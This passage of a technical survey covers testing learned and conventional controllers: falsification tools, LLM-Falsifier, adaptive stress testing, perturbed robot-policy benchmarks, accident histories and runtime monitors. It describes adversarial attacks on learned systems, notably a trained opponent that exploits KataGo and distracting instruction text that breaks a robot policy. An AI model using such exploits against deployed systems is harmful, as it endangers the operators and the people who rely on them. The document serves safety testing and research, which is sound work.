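| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | −13.56 |
| 0.9 | −0.23 | −17.58 |

A falsification tool minimises ρ over the inputs. It tries starts of 0.2 and 0.4 on the copy, moves on to 0.6 and then 0.7 because larger starts score lower, and stops with a counterexample after four simulations. The scores fell towards the failure but did not show how close it was, because up to 0.6 they are the same as those of the designed law, which meets this requirement up to 0.82.

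Robustness can also mislead a search when a requirement mixes units. One standard requirement for a car with an automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. The requirement counts as satisfied whenever the engine condition fails, so a run in which the engine reaches 3,400 scores at least 400, and changing the car's speed by a few units does not change the score.

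### How the first searches fared on neural controllers

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first public benchmark of industrial systems with learned controllers. It contains nine simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, a lane-keeping assistant and a wind turbine. Each has a conventional controller and alternatives trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Several of the safety requirements have the same form as the example above, such as the requirement that the reactor's error stay within 0.5 from second 25 to second 30.

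They then ran two established falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search algorithms each. Every algorithm had 30 attempts at each controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The results varied widely:

- On the reactor, every algorithm broke the conventional controller in at least 28 of 30 attempts, and none ever broke any of the three learned ones.
- On an engine's fuel controller, one of Breach's algorithms broke two of the three learned controllers in all 30 attempts, after six or seven simulations on average, but never broke the conventional one. S-TaLiRo's algorithms did the reverse. They broke the conventional controller in 9 and 11 attempts and never broke the learned ones.
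- On a lane-keeping assistant, all four algorithms broke three of the four learned controllers in nearly every attempt, and none broke the fourth.

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. The fuel controller results support this, because each tool missed failures that the other found easily. The reactor results are weaker evidence because no one knew whether the reactor's learned controllers had a fault to find. A result of 0 out of 30 could mean a poor search or a good controller, and the benchmark would have needed planted faults to distinguish the two.

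The same group also combined the conventional and learned fuel controllers by switching between them at random. When the switching happened every 0.1 seconds, no search found a failure. When it happened once a second, Breach's algorithms each found a failure in 29 or 30 of 30 attempts. This contradicts the earlier design assumption that switching modes is harmless, and testing either controller alone would not have revealed the problem.

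### Searching a model of the system

Every simulation takes time, so recent tools try to get more information from each one. They fit a fast approximation of the system, called a surrogate, to the runs so far, search for an input that makes the surrogate fail, and then try that input on the real system. If the real system passes, they add the new run to the data to improve the surrogate.

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared two surrogates on 37 problems, most of them with conventional controllers. The surrogates were a neural network that predicts the system's state and a decision tree that predicts robustness from yes-or-no tests on the input. The tests on the path to a leaf with negative predicted robustness form a set of inequalities, and the tool samples inputs that satisfy them. The tree method found failures in 33 of the 37 problems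 and the network method in 14, partly because the network method could not handle many of the requirements. The tree method usually needed more simulations than competing tools, but it found failures in an F-16 collision-avoidance model that most of those tools had missed.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, go further and learn equations of motion. Their tool, FalConN, works in a loop:

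1. Run the system once with an input that jumps between its extreme values.
2. Train a network to predict how fast each variable changes.
3. Replace the network with a short formula that fits it closely, so that an optimiser can compute exact gradients.
4. Solve for the input that makes the formula's robustness as low as possible.
5. Run that input on the real system. If it passes, return to step 2 with the extra data.

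FalConN was tested on a magnet that a neural controller holds in the air above a coil. The main requirement, NN, is that whenever the magnet strays too far from its reference position, it must return within two seconds and then stay close for one second. NNβ is the same with a looser tolerance, and NNx describes the first three seconds in more detail. FalConN made the controller violate NN and NNβ by moving the reference repeatedly, so the magnet never had time to settle.

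### Language models as falsifiers

A person asked to make a car exceed a speed limit would know to press the accelerator without a trial run. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, September 2026) uses a language model to bring this kind of knowledge to a search for inputs that violate a specification. The tool, LLM-Falsifier, prompts the model with the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts, including the robustness of each and the moment it came closest to a violation. The model proposes one new input, a simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

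One requirement is that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Full throttle for part of the run gave a top speed of 119.6 in that window and a robustness of 0.4, while full throttle throughout gave 120.2 and −0.2. Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The language model found one on its first simulation in all ten attempts by proposing full throttle and no braking.

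LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, counting two ties. The results were different for the four requirements on neural controllers. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts and, after the comma, the average number of simulations in the successful attempts. FReaK, the best tool on most of these problems in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, also uses a surrogate of the dynamics, but a linear one. SC is a steam condenser with a neural controller.

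| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | FalConN | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10, 38.6 | 10, 2.0 | 10, 3.0 | 1, 97.0 |
| NNβ | 0 | 10, 30.9 | 10, 2.4 | 0 |
| NNx | 0 | 10, 192.3 | 6, 4.8 | 10, 1.0 |
| SC | 0 | 10, 45.1 | not tested | 0 |
| Most simulations allowed | 1,500 | 1,500 | 10 | 100 |

Averaging only over successful attempts makes a tool that stops early look more efficient than it is. If FalConN's four failed attempts on NNx each used all ten simulations, it needed about 11 simulations per failure found, still far fewer than FReaK needed.

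The smaller budget does not explain the language model's poor results on NN, NNβ and SC, because FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on average for each. On NN, even random sampling did much better than the language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that the method works best when names such as "throttle" and "speed" reveal cause and effect. A reader cannot infer from the name of a reference signal where a neural network will go wrong. The language model's success on NNx may not depend on names, because a smaller model also succeeded there on its first simulation when the prompt left out the names and the formula. Some simple first guess, such as the middle of each range, may be enough. Current models may narrow the gap, since the main experiments used gpt-5-mini, a small model well behind today's best, and it did better than the two weaker models on most of the hard requirements.

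The condenser also shows why a search that finds no failures means little by itself. Two methods in the table found none in 20 combined attempts, and an auditor who saw only those results might have approved a controller that FReaK made fail every time.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Some failures say little about a system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, so a search that accepts any failure will keep finding crashes of this kind. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. The tester supplies a probability model p for the disturbances x₀, x₁ and so on, such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of pedestrians, and the method solves

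maximise p(x₀) · p(x₁) · … · p(x_T), subject to the run ending in a failure

In the full method, p may also depend on the current state. Suppose gusts are independent from second to second and normally distributed around zero, and a drone hits the ground after either one gust of six standard deviations or three gusts in a row of three standard deviations each. The logarithm of a normal density falls by half the square of the gust, measured in standard deviations, so over three seconds the single gust lowers it by 6²/2 = 18 and the series lowers it by 3 × 3²/2 = 13.5. The series is therefore e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely. A search for the lowest robustness would return whichever drives the drone down harder.

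Lee and colleagues train an agent by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. At each step the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end the agent receives a bonus if the system failed, regardless of how bad the crash was, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the system escaped failure.

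If the bonus is too small, the agent does best by never disturbing the drone. With log-probability measured relative to still air, a calm run in which the drone stays two metres above the ground scores −2. The series of gusts scores the bonus minus 13.5, so it scores higher than the calm run only if the bonus exceeds 11.5. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes this problem and notes that testers may also lack a useful measure of distance to failure. The paper uses an exploration algorithm that does not need such a measure. The algorithm finds collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning techniques failed to find any.

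The method needs very little access to the system. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. They received the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state. Their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, so anyone could replay a failure exactly. A second version of the method runs a new system and an old one side by side and looks for the most likely case in which only the new one fails. This version would suit updates to learned policies, since retraining can introduce new faults.

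Researchers have since changed the search algorithm and the application. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning takes less effort than the earlier tree search and finds failures that are more likely to occur. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

The result depends on the accuracy of the probability model p. A disturbance that p leaves out can never appear in the result, and one whose probability p underestimates will rank too low. The most likely failure is also only a single path, so it does not give the total probability of failure, which is the sum over all failing paths and may come mostly from many individually unlikely ones.

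### Perturbing robot policies

Most published work on robot arms applies a fixed list of changes to the test conditions and counts how often the robot still succeeds. This surveys conditions rather than searching for failures, because nothing steers the tests towards them. The policies tested are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a specified can of soup. They have built several perturbed versions of it, including LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-MOR.

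*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models, in percent.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
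| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The three models score within three points of one another on the original tasks but differ by up to 55 points when the camera moves. Part of the difference comes from which cameras the policy uses. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the robot's wrist camera scored 95.3% on the original tasks but 16.8% with a changed viewpoint.

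A rewording test cannot distinguish a policy that understands the instruction from one that ignores it, so good results with new wording do not establish that the policies understand it. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the robot still tended to reach for the original object. In those tasks the policy had largely learned which movement goes with which scene.

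Newer policies do better, although a gap remains. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that a policy describing movements relative to its visual input scored 69.7% when the viewpoint changed and 66.0% when the starting pose changed. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another policy scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% over the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without additional training.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) added graded severity, which an auditor needs. It applied 22 perturbations, each at three strengths, to seven policies, for a total of 93,800 runs. The perturbations include delayed commands, faulty joint readings and instructions with distracting extra text. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without perturbations and 39.7% to 62.7% with them. Two policies that both scored 95% on the clean tasks scored 57.4% and 49.7% on the perturbed ones.

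Here are some of the responses to increasing strength, as a percentage of each policy's clean success rate:

| Perturbation and policy | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| Motion blur, TBD-VLA | about 68 | about 68 | about 68 |
| Distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |

Only the first row resembles the gradual decline a control engineer would expect. TBD-VLA loses a third of its successes under slight blur and no more under heavy blur. OpenVLA-OFT fails almost completely under the mildest distracting text, while five of the other policies keep 60% to 73% of their success. When the robot's joint readings are missing, four policies do about as well at the strongest setting as at the mildest, or slightly better. With 200 runs per setting, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but these patterns are far larger.

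Fei and colleagues chose the camera positions in advance, so none of these numbers is a worst case. A search for the positions that minimise success would probably find worse ones.

### Go programs and trained opponents

A deliberate search can find failures in a program that performs very well on average, as research on the game of Go shows. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, learned from millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This opponent won nearly all its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones, and KataGo failed to respond until the ring was lost. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat top programs without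 computer help.

Ordinary opponents, including other copies of KataGo, almost never create such positions, so even a very large number of ordinary games would have been unlikely to reveal the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all the defended programs, most of them by using another version of the same encirclement. The search has to start afresh after each repair, because an auditor who replayed only the old attack would have wrongly passed some of the repaired programs.

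### What a learned policy lacks

The stress tests by Mandrioli and colleagues relied on a linear model to predict the right output, and on larger and faster inputs usually being worse. A policy that picks up cans has no such model. If a robot reaches left for a can on the left, you can't usefully apply the linear rule to predict what it should do with two cans, or with a can twice as far away.

The ordering by severity, which already had exceptions in conventional systems, may not hold at all for learned policies. A tester who started with the strongest distracting text and reduced its strength, expecting to reach a harmless level, would find none for OpenVLA-OFT. For TBD-VLA, the strength of motion blur hardly matters once there is any.

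The linear model and the ordering by severity together made the conventional search small. For a given shape of reference, tests differed only in size and speed, so 100 values of each gave 10,000 tests. A learned policy may respond to every feature of its input separately. With 100 values per dimension, six dimensions need 10¹² tests, which would take about 32 years at a thousand per second. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions. Conventional plants can have just as many inputs, but engineers could justify ignoring most combinations because the design was linear.

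A fault can also have no effect on the robustness of nearby inputs. Suppose a drone's camera-based controller fails only when the sun is within one particular degree of the compass. The robustness is the same at the other 359 degrees, so a minimiser has no slope to follow and does no better than chance. A hundred random directions would include the bad one with a probability of 24%. The car with the automatic transmission is a milder case. Gears take only whole values, so the robustness of some requirements stays at fixed levels over large ranges of inputs. On two of these requirements, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation. Random sampling found one in one of ten attempts on one requirement and three of ten on the other, after more than 900 simulations on average.

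### Partial replacements

A symmetry check can partly replace the linear model. The one-variable plant behaves the same on both sides of its target, so a start at −0.5 should produce the mirror image of the trajectory from 0.5. If the training recordings had covered only deviations from −0.3 to 0.6, this check would reveal the copy's fault, because the copy would recover from 0.5 but diverge from −0.5. However, the copy trained on the original recordings passes the check at every start, because its fault is the same on both sides.

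Similar relations can be used to test robot policies. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should leave the robot's movement unchanged, while asking for a different object should change where the robot moves. The experiments by Fei and colleagues show that testers need to check both relations, because a policy that ignores its instructions passes every test of the first and can be caught only by testing the second.

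Surrogates let testers learn more from each simulation, and they can guide tests of both learned agents and physical plants. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses trained models to predict which test states lead to failure. With a budget of 150,000 tests over three environments, its method exposed failures in a larger share of tests than random testing did. But a surrogate fitted to the drone's scores at a hundred harmless sun directions would predict harmless scores everywhere.

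*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester may conclude when the budget runs out. Its algorithm divides the input space into regions and fits a separate statistical model of robustness to each, which also estimates its own uncertainty. It labels a region as passing or failing once the model's uncertainty is low enough, and splits regions that remain unclear. The algorithm then estimates how much of the input space fails and where, which is more useful to an auditor than a single counterexample. Using separate models allows for sudden jumps in robustness between regions, such as the one at 0.6 in the learned copy, but each model still assumes that robustness varies smoothly enough within its region for the samples there to be informative.

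Weighting by likelihood makes it easier to search many dimensions, because most combinations of inputs almost never occur and the search can leave them until last. This works well for gusts and sensor noise, whose frequencies engineers can measure, but badly for opponents. A probability model fitted to ordinary Go games would rank the encirclement that beats KataGo among the least likely ways to lose, yet anyone who has read about it can play it on purpose. If strangers can reach a policy, for example by giving it written instructions, testers also need a search that ignores likelihood and rewards only failure.

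## Accidents and field records

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulators, during tests meant to find them. Accident investigators start from an unplanned failure and work back to the assumption behind it. The most detailed public records come from aviation and rocketry. The older cases below had no learned components, but they show what happens when real machines leave the conditions their designers expected.

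### The X-15 in 1967

The X-15 rocket plane reached Mach 6.7 and altitudes above 100 kilometres. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of a flight, so no single controller gain suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft therefore carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. Engineers could design the controller without knowing the aerodynamics accurately. But the method assumes that any oscillation comes from too high a gain, and that the control surfaces can keep up with the commands.

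The surfaces could turn at no more than 26° per second. At that rate, a surface can follow a command that swings 4° either way once a second, because the command never changes faster than about 25° per second. If the swing grows to 15° either way, the surface moves only 6.5° either way and lags the command by 0.18 seconds, or 64° of phase. Added to the other lags in the loop, this delay can make a correction arrive after the motion has reversed.

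During development, NASA's engineers saw on a ground simulator that the aircraft followed a small roll command well but a large one badly. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a large pitch command could leave no surface travel for roll. This later happened on two flights, and the pilot briefly lost roll control. One of these incidents began with a modest pitch command. Large signals had saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

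The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

- **10:30:07** The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft with all systems working.
- **10:31:07** At about 27 kilometres, the motor of a wing-tip experiment starts arcing. It disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.
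- **10:31:40** Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, exceeds the specified bank angles, and the aircraft starts to drift slowly to the right.
- **10:33:05** He switches to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. He apparently forgets to disengage the adaptive controller.
- **10:34:01** He reports a spin.
- **10:34:30** After three turns the aircraft leaves the spin, upside down in a 45° dive.
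- **10:34:37** The adaptive controller starts to oscillate and drives the surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate.
- **10:34:54** The aircraft begins to break up.

The first assumption to fail was that the experiment, which had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, was fit for all flight conditions. NASA (2015) explains that the engineers lacked the motor's original specifications and did not know that it contained a high-voltage part, which arced in the thin air. Barshi and colleagues list management's failure to require environmental tests of such equipment among the causes. A test in a low-pressure chamber would probably have exposed the fault.

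The oscillation is harder to find by testing. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later analysis of the accident, told NASA that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it. He used describing functions, a classical technique that replaces a nonlinear part with a gain and lag that depend on the oscillation's size, much as in the 26° example.

*Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild, 2021) shows how a simulation can miss this kind of fault. The paper models an X-15 at landing, without the adaptive controller, flown by a pilot who corrects the pitch angle in proportion to the error. In linear theory, the aircraft stays stable until the pilot reacts 7.1 times as strongly as the baseline. With a control surface that can move no faster than 15° per second, a lasting oscillation becomes possible at 2.4 times the baseline. Just above that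 value, the simulated aircraft recovers from a small push but oscillates indefinitely after a larger one, so a tester who tried only small pushes would have passed it. In this model, a faster surface doesn't remove the oscillation, but a larger push is needed to start it.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that nobody predicted the effect of rate limiting before the X-15 and Gripen accidents. That claim is too strong for the X-15, given what NASA had seen on its simulator and in two earlier flights.

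### Rerunning the flight with a modern controller

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky ask how the controller and the aircraft together could have produced the crash, and what a modern adaptive controller would have done. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes a simulation in detail. They had no recorded data from the flight, so they worked from the radio transcript. To represent the electrical disturbance, they removed 80% of the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch-and-roll surface 80 seconds into the run.

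The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the adaptive gains began to cycle. This resembles the real flight, but the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. When Dydek and colleagues substituted their own controller, which has a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre despite the damage. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

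That claim goes well beyond the evidence. Nobody measured an 80% loss. The simulated loss is also permanent, while the real disturbance stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The new controller's equations include a term for this kind of loss, so the test stays within the controller's assumptions. The paper limits the surfaces' position to 30° but mentions no rate limit, although the real surfaces were moving at their maximum rate just before the aircraft broke up.

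Several of the other causes lay outside the control law. Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have read one as if it were the other. Ground controllers kept telling him he looked good, although their own data had turned erratic a minute after launch. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it when they had clear signs of malfunction. They also think disengaging the adaptive controller would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The simulation therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the new controller tolerates one severe actuator fault that the reconstructed old one does not.

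### The Gripen in 1989 and 1993

The Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is highly unstable without its flight computer, which can stabilise it only if the control surfaces move about as fast as the computer commands. Saab, the manufacturer, lost a prototype in February 1989 and a production aircraft in August 1993. Test pilot Lars Rådeström was flying both times and survived. In the first crash, the aircraft swung violently from side to side and rolled over on the ground. According to Aeroseum's museum history, *The Gripen*, investigators found that the pilot and the control system had ended up working against each other.

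*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), describes the second crash. Rådeström was displaying the aircraft over central Stockholm and had just finished a slow left turn at about 300 kilometres an hour. To level out, he briefly moved the stick fully right while pushing it forward. After about 20° of roll he reversed the stick, but the aircraft still rolled some 20° past level. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed forward again. The aircraft then swung in roll and pitch. After two swings he pulled back, the nose rose very high at low speed, and he ejected. The aircraft fell on an island in the city, where one woman suffered burns that kept her in hospital for about three weeks.

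FlightGlobal attributes both crashes to extreme stick movements that saturated the flight computers, combined with the limited speed of the control surfaces. The aircraft responded late, and a pilot who sees no response tends to move the stick further, which lengthens the delay. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation, but the term overstates the pilot's responsibility. SHK identified deficiencies in the control system as the cause of both crashes. Saab's later software added 11 filters that limit the effect of stick movements when the surfaces approach their maximum speed.

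Testing apparently found this fault before the 1993 accident. *Controls Caused Gripen Crash*, Australian Aviation's news report on the accident, calls it a known problem and notes that earlier tests had shown that extreme inputs could cause a loss of control. If the report is right, the mistake was to assume that no pilot would make such inputs in service. According to FV-Nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994), a Swedish parliamentary commission found that the government should have reported the control system's problems to parliament more clearly in the years before the 1989 crash.

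Experience may well have made that assumption look safer than it was. Rådeström had flown about 50 displays in the Gripen, including the 1992 Farnborough air show. Those flights are good evidence about the combinations of speed and stick movement he used, but very weak evidence about a full roll command combined with a forward push at low speed.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Even without extreme inputs, the first Ariane 5 rocket's planned trajectory took it outside its validated region. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres and exploded (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

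Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 in Ariane 5's inertial reference units, which tell the rocket where it is and which way it points. One function aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This served a purpose on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The function computed a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold no value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had always fit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large, and the software had no protection against a failed conversion.

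The backup unit ran the same program on nearly the same data, so both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The main computer then read diagnostic output from a failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. A backup unit protects against random hardware faults, but this design also relied on the assumption that the two units would not fail for the same reason.

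A single test of the inertial units on the planned Ariane 5 trajectory could have found the error, without an elaborate search like those in the previous sections. The Inquiry Board concluded that the reviews and tests, though extensive, had not adequately analyzed and tested the inertial units or the complete flight control system. BTW Media adds that the specification for the units left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and that tests of the full control loop used simulated outputs instead of the real units. The faulty code therefore never ran in those tests. Investigators later reproduced the failure by simulation.

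### Road vehicles with learned components

The automated-vehicle cases involve networks trained on camera images and other sensor data. They also raise more sharply than the older cases the question of whether the system was operating in the conditions it was meant for, which developers usually declare. A crash outside those conditions suggests that the limits were poorly enforced. If the crash happened inside them, the system failed at something its developer had said it could do.

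In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Tesla cars equipped with Full Self-Driving, which steers from camera images while a human supervises. The agency had received four reports of crashes after cars entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The system relies on its cameras being able to see the road well enough to drive. Tesla's manuals warn that bright light and bad weather can impair the cameras, but drivers could still use the system in those conditions. NHTSA therefore set out to examine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

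These crashes breached the declared conditions if the manual's warning counts as a limit, but the software failed if it was supposed to detect when visibility was too poor for it to work. Either way, a tester could have looked for the problem in advance, because glare and fog are foreseeable and can be graded by severity, like the image perturbations used on robot arms. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and the four reports alone do not show whether a network misread the images or the human supervisor reacted too late.

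Robotaxis passing stopped school buses are a clearer case of failure inside the declared conditions. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its driverless cars stop for a school bus and then drive around it. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes in that school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles for a further software fix. School buses are common on the streets where Waymo offers rides, so the company could have staged such encounters on a test track. The recall covered the driving software as a whole, and it does not show whether a learned component misread the bus or a written rule let the car proceed.

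In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a collision from the side and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. Pulling over clears the road for other traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The choice to pull over relied on that assumption, and a better-trained network would have helped only by recognising that it was false. The crash happened on an ordinary city street, again inside the declared conditions.

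### How often assumptions fail

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a mechanism is real. The 1967 accident, for example, showed that the MH-96's oscillation occurred outside the simulator. Estimating how often a mechanism causes harm also requires counting the occasions when the same assumption failed without causing harm.

The X-15 is unusual because its instruments recorded the controller's gains throughout the programme. NASA found that the gain had strayed from its intended value on every flight, usually with no consequence. Of the adaptive controller's 65 flights, two included a brief loss of roll control and one ended in a crash. The full record shows that the danger came from particular combinations, such as a gain at its maximum together with a command large enough to saturate the control surfaces. Someone who had only the accident file might conclude that any wrong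 gain is deadly, while a pilot who had flown the aircraft several times might conclude that it is harmless.

That record still gives no reliable accident rate for adaptive controllers in general. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only one to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. A single crash with so many causes cannot show how much the controller contributed, or how often it would have failed without the arcing motor and the confusing display.

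Road data have the opposite problem, because there are many vehicles but few records of trips without incident. If drivers had used Tesla's system in glare, fog or dust 10,000 times, the four reported crashes would amount to one in every 2,500 uses. If they had used it ten million times, the rate would be one in 2.5 million. The four reports are consistent with either rate, and they may not include every crash. Even an accurate rate would need to be compared with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

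The Austin figures are better in that they include illegal passes that hurt nobody and would never have appeared in a crash database. Cameras on the district's buses recorded them. But the cameras record only violations. To calculate a failure rate from the 19 passes, an investigator would also need to know how many times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus and waited, which has to come from the vehicles' own logs.

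## Checking assumptions during operation

A runtime monitor checks assumptions while the system is running, so that a person or a backup controller may be able to intervene before a failed assumption causes damage. The most rigorous monitors come from a proof about the system, but learned policies often have no such proof, so their monitors rely on statistics.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

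ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, starts from a model that engineers have already proved safe. It works as follows, according to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*:

1. Engineers model the controller and the plant, and prove that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe.
2. A theorem prover turns the model into a formula about two successive sets of measurements. The formula is true only if the model could have moved from the first set to the second.
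3. During operation, the monitor puts the real measurements into the formula. If it is true, the proof covers the new state.
4. If it is false, a safe fallback takes over.

Platzer's example is a bouncing ball with height x and velocity v. Writing x⁺ and v⁺ for the next measurements and g for gravity, part of the formula is

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

The model assumes the ball loses no energy when it bounces. A real ball might hit the ground at 5 metres per second and leave at 4. Its height is the same just before and after the bounce, so the left side is 0, but the right side is 9. The monitor therefore reports a violation. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to this ball.

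For the one-variable plant x′ = x + u, suppose the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 time units and the command stays constant in between. The model predicts x⁺ = (x + u)e^0.1 − u. A steady gust of 0.2 makes the next reading 0.021 higher than predicted, whatever the state. If the sensor is accurate to 0.004, sensor error alone can cause a discrepancy of at most 0.0084, so the monitor detects the gust after one step, even when x is near zero and the system is not yet in danger. If the sensor is accurate only to 0.02, the gust can go unnoticed.

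*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors do not fully reveal. It also notes that a monitor detects a violation of the physical model only through its effects. A fallback that would have worked when the violation began therefore starts only after the alarm, when it may be too late.

A second kind of ModelPlex monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuator, so nobody has to analyse the network that produced it. The check can allow any command that leaves recovery possible. In the example, with commands lasting 0.1 time units, the check accepts every permitted push at x = 0.7. At 0.9 it rejects any outward push above 0.05, and at 0.95 it requires an inward push of at least 0.47. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex with a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.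 The formulas assume exact arithmetic, which real processors lack, so Platzer also describes VeriPhy, a tool that translates them into machine code with a proof that the translation is correct.

### Estimating confidence in each assumption

Some assumptions are hard to check with a formula because no sensor measures them directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each one holds:

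1. They verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them guarantees safety.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded runs, so that the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor gives 0.8.
3. They combine the monitors' outputs into one confidence that the guarantee applies. If safety requires two assumptions together, the simplest combination is to multiply.

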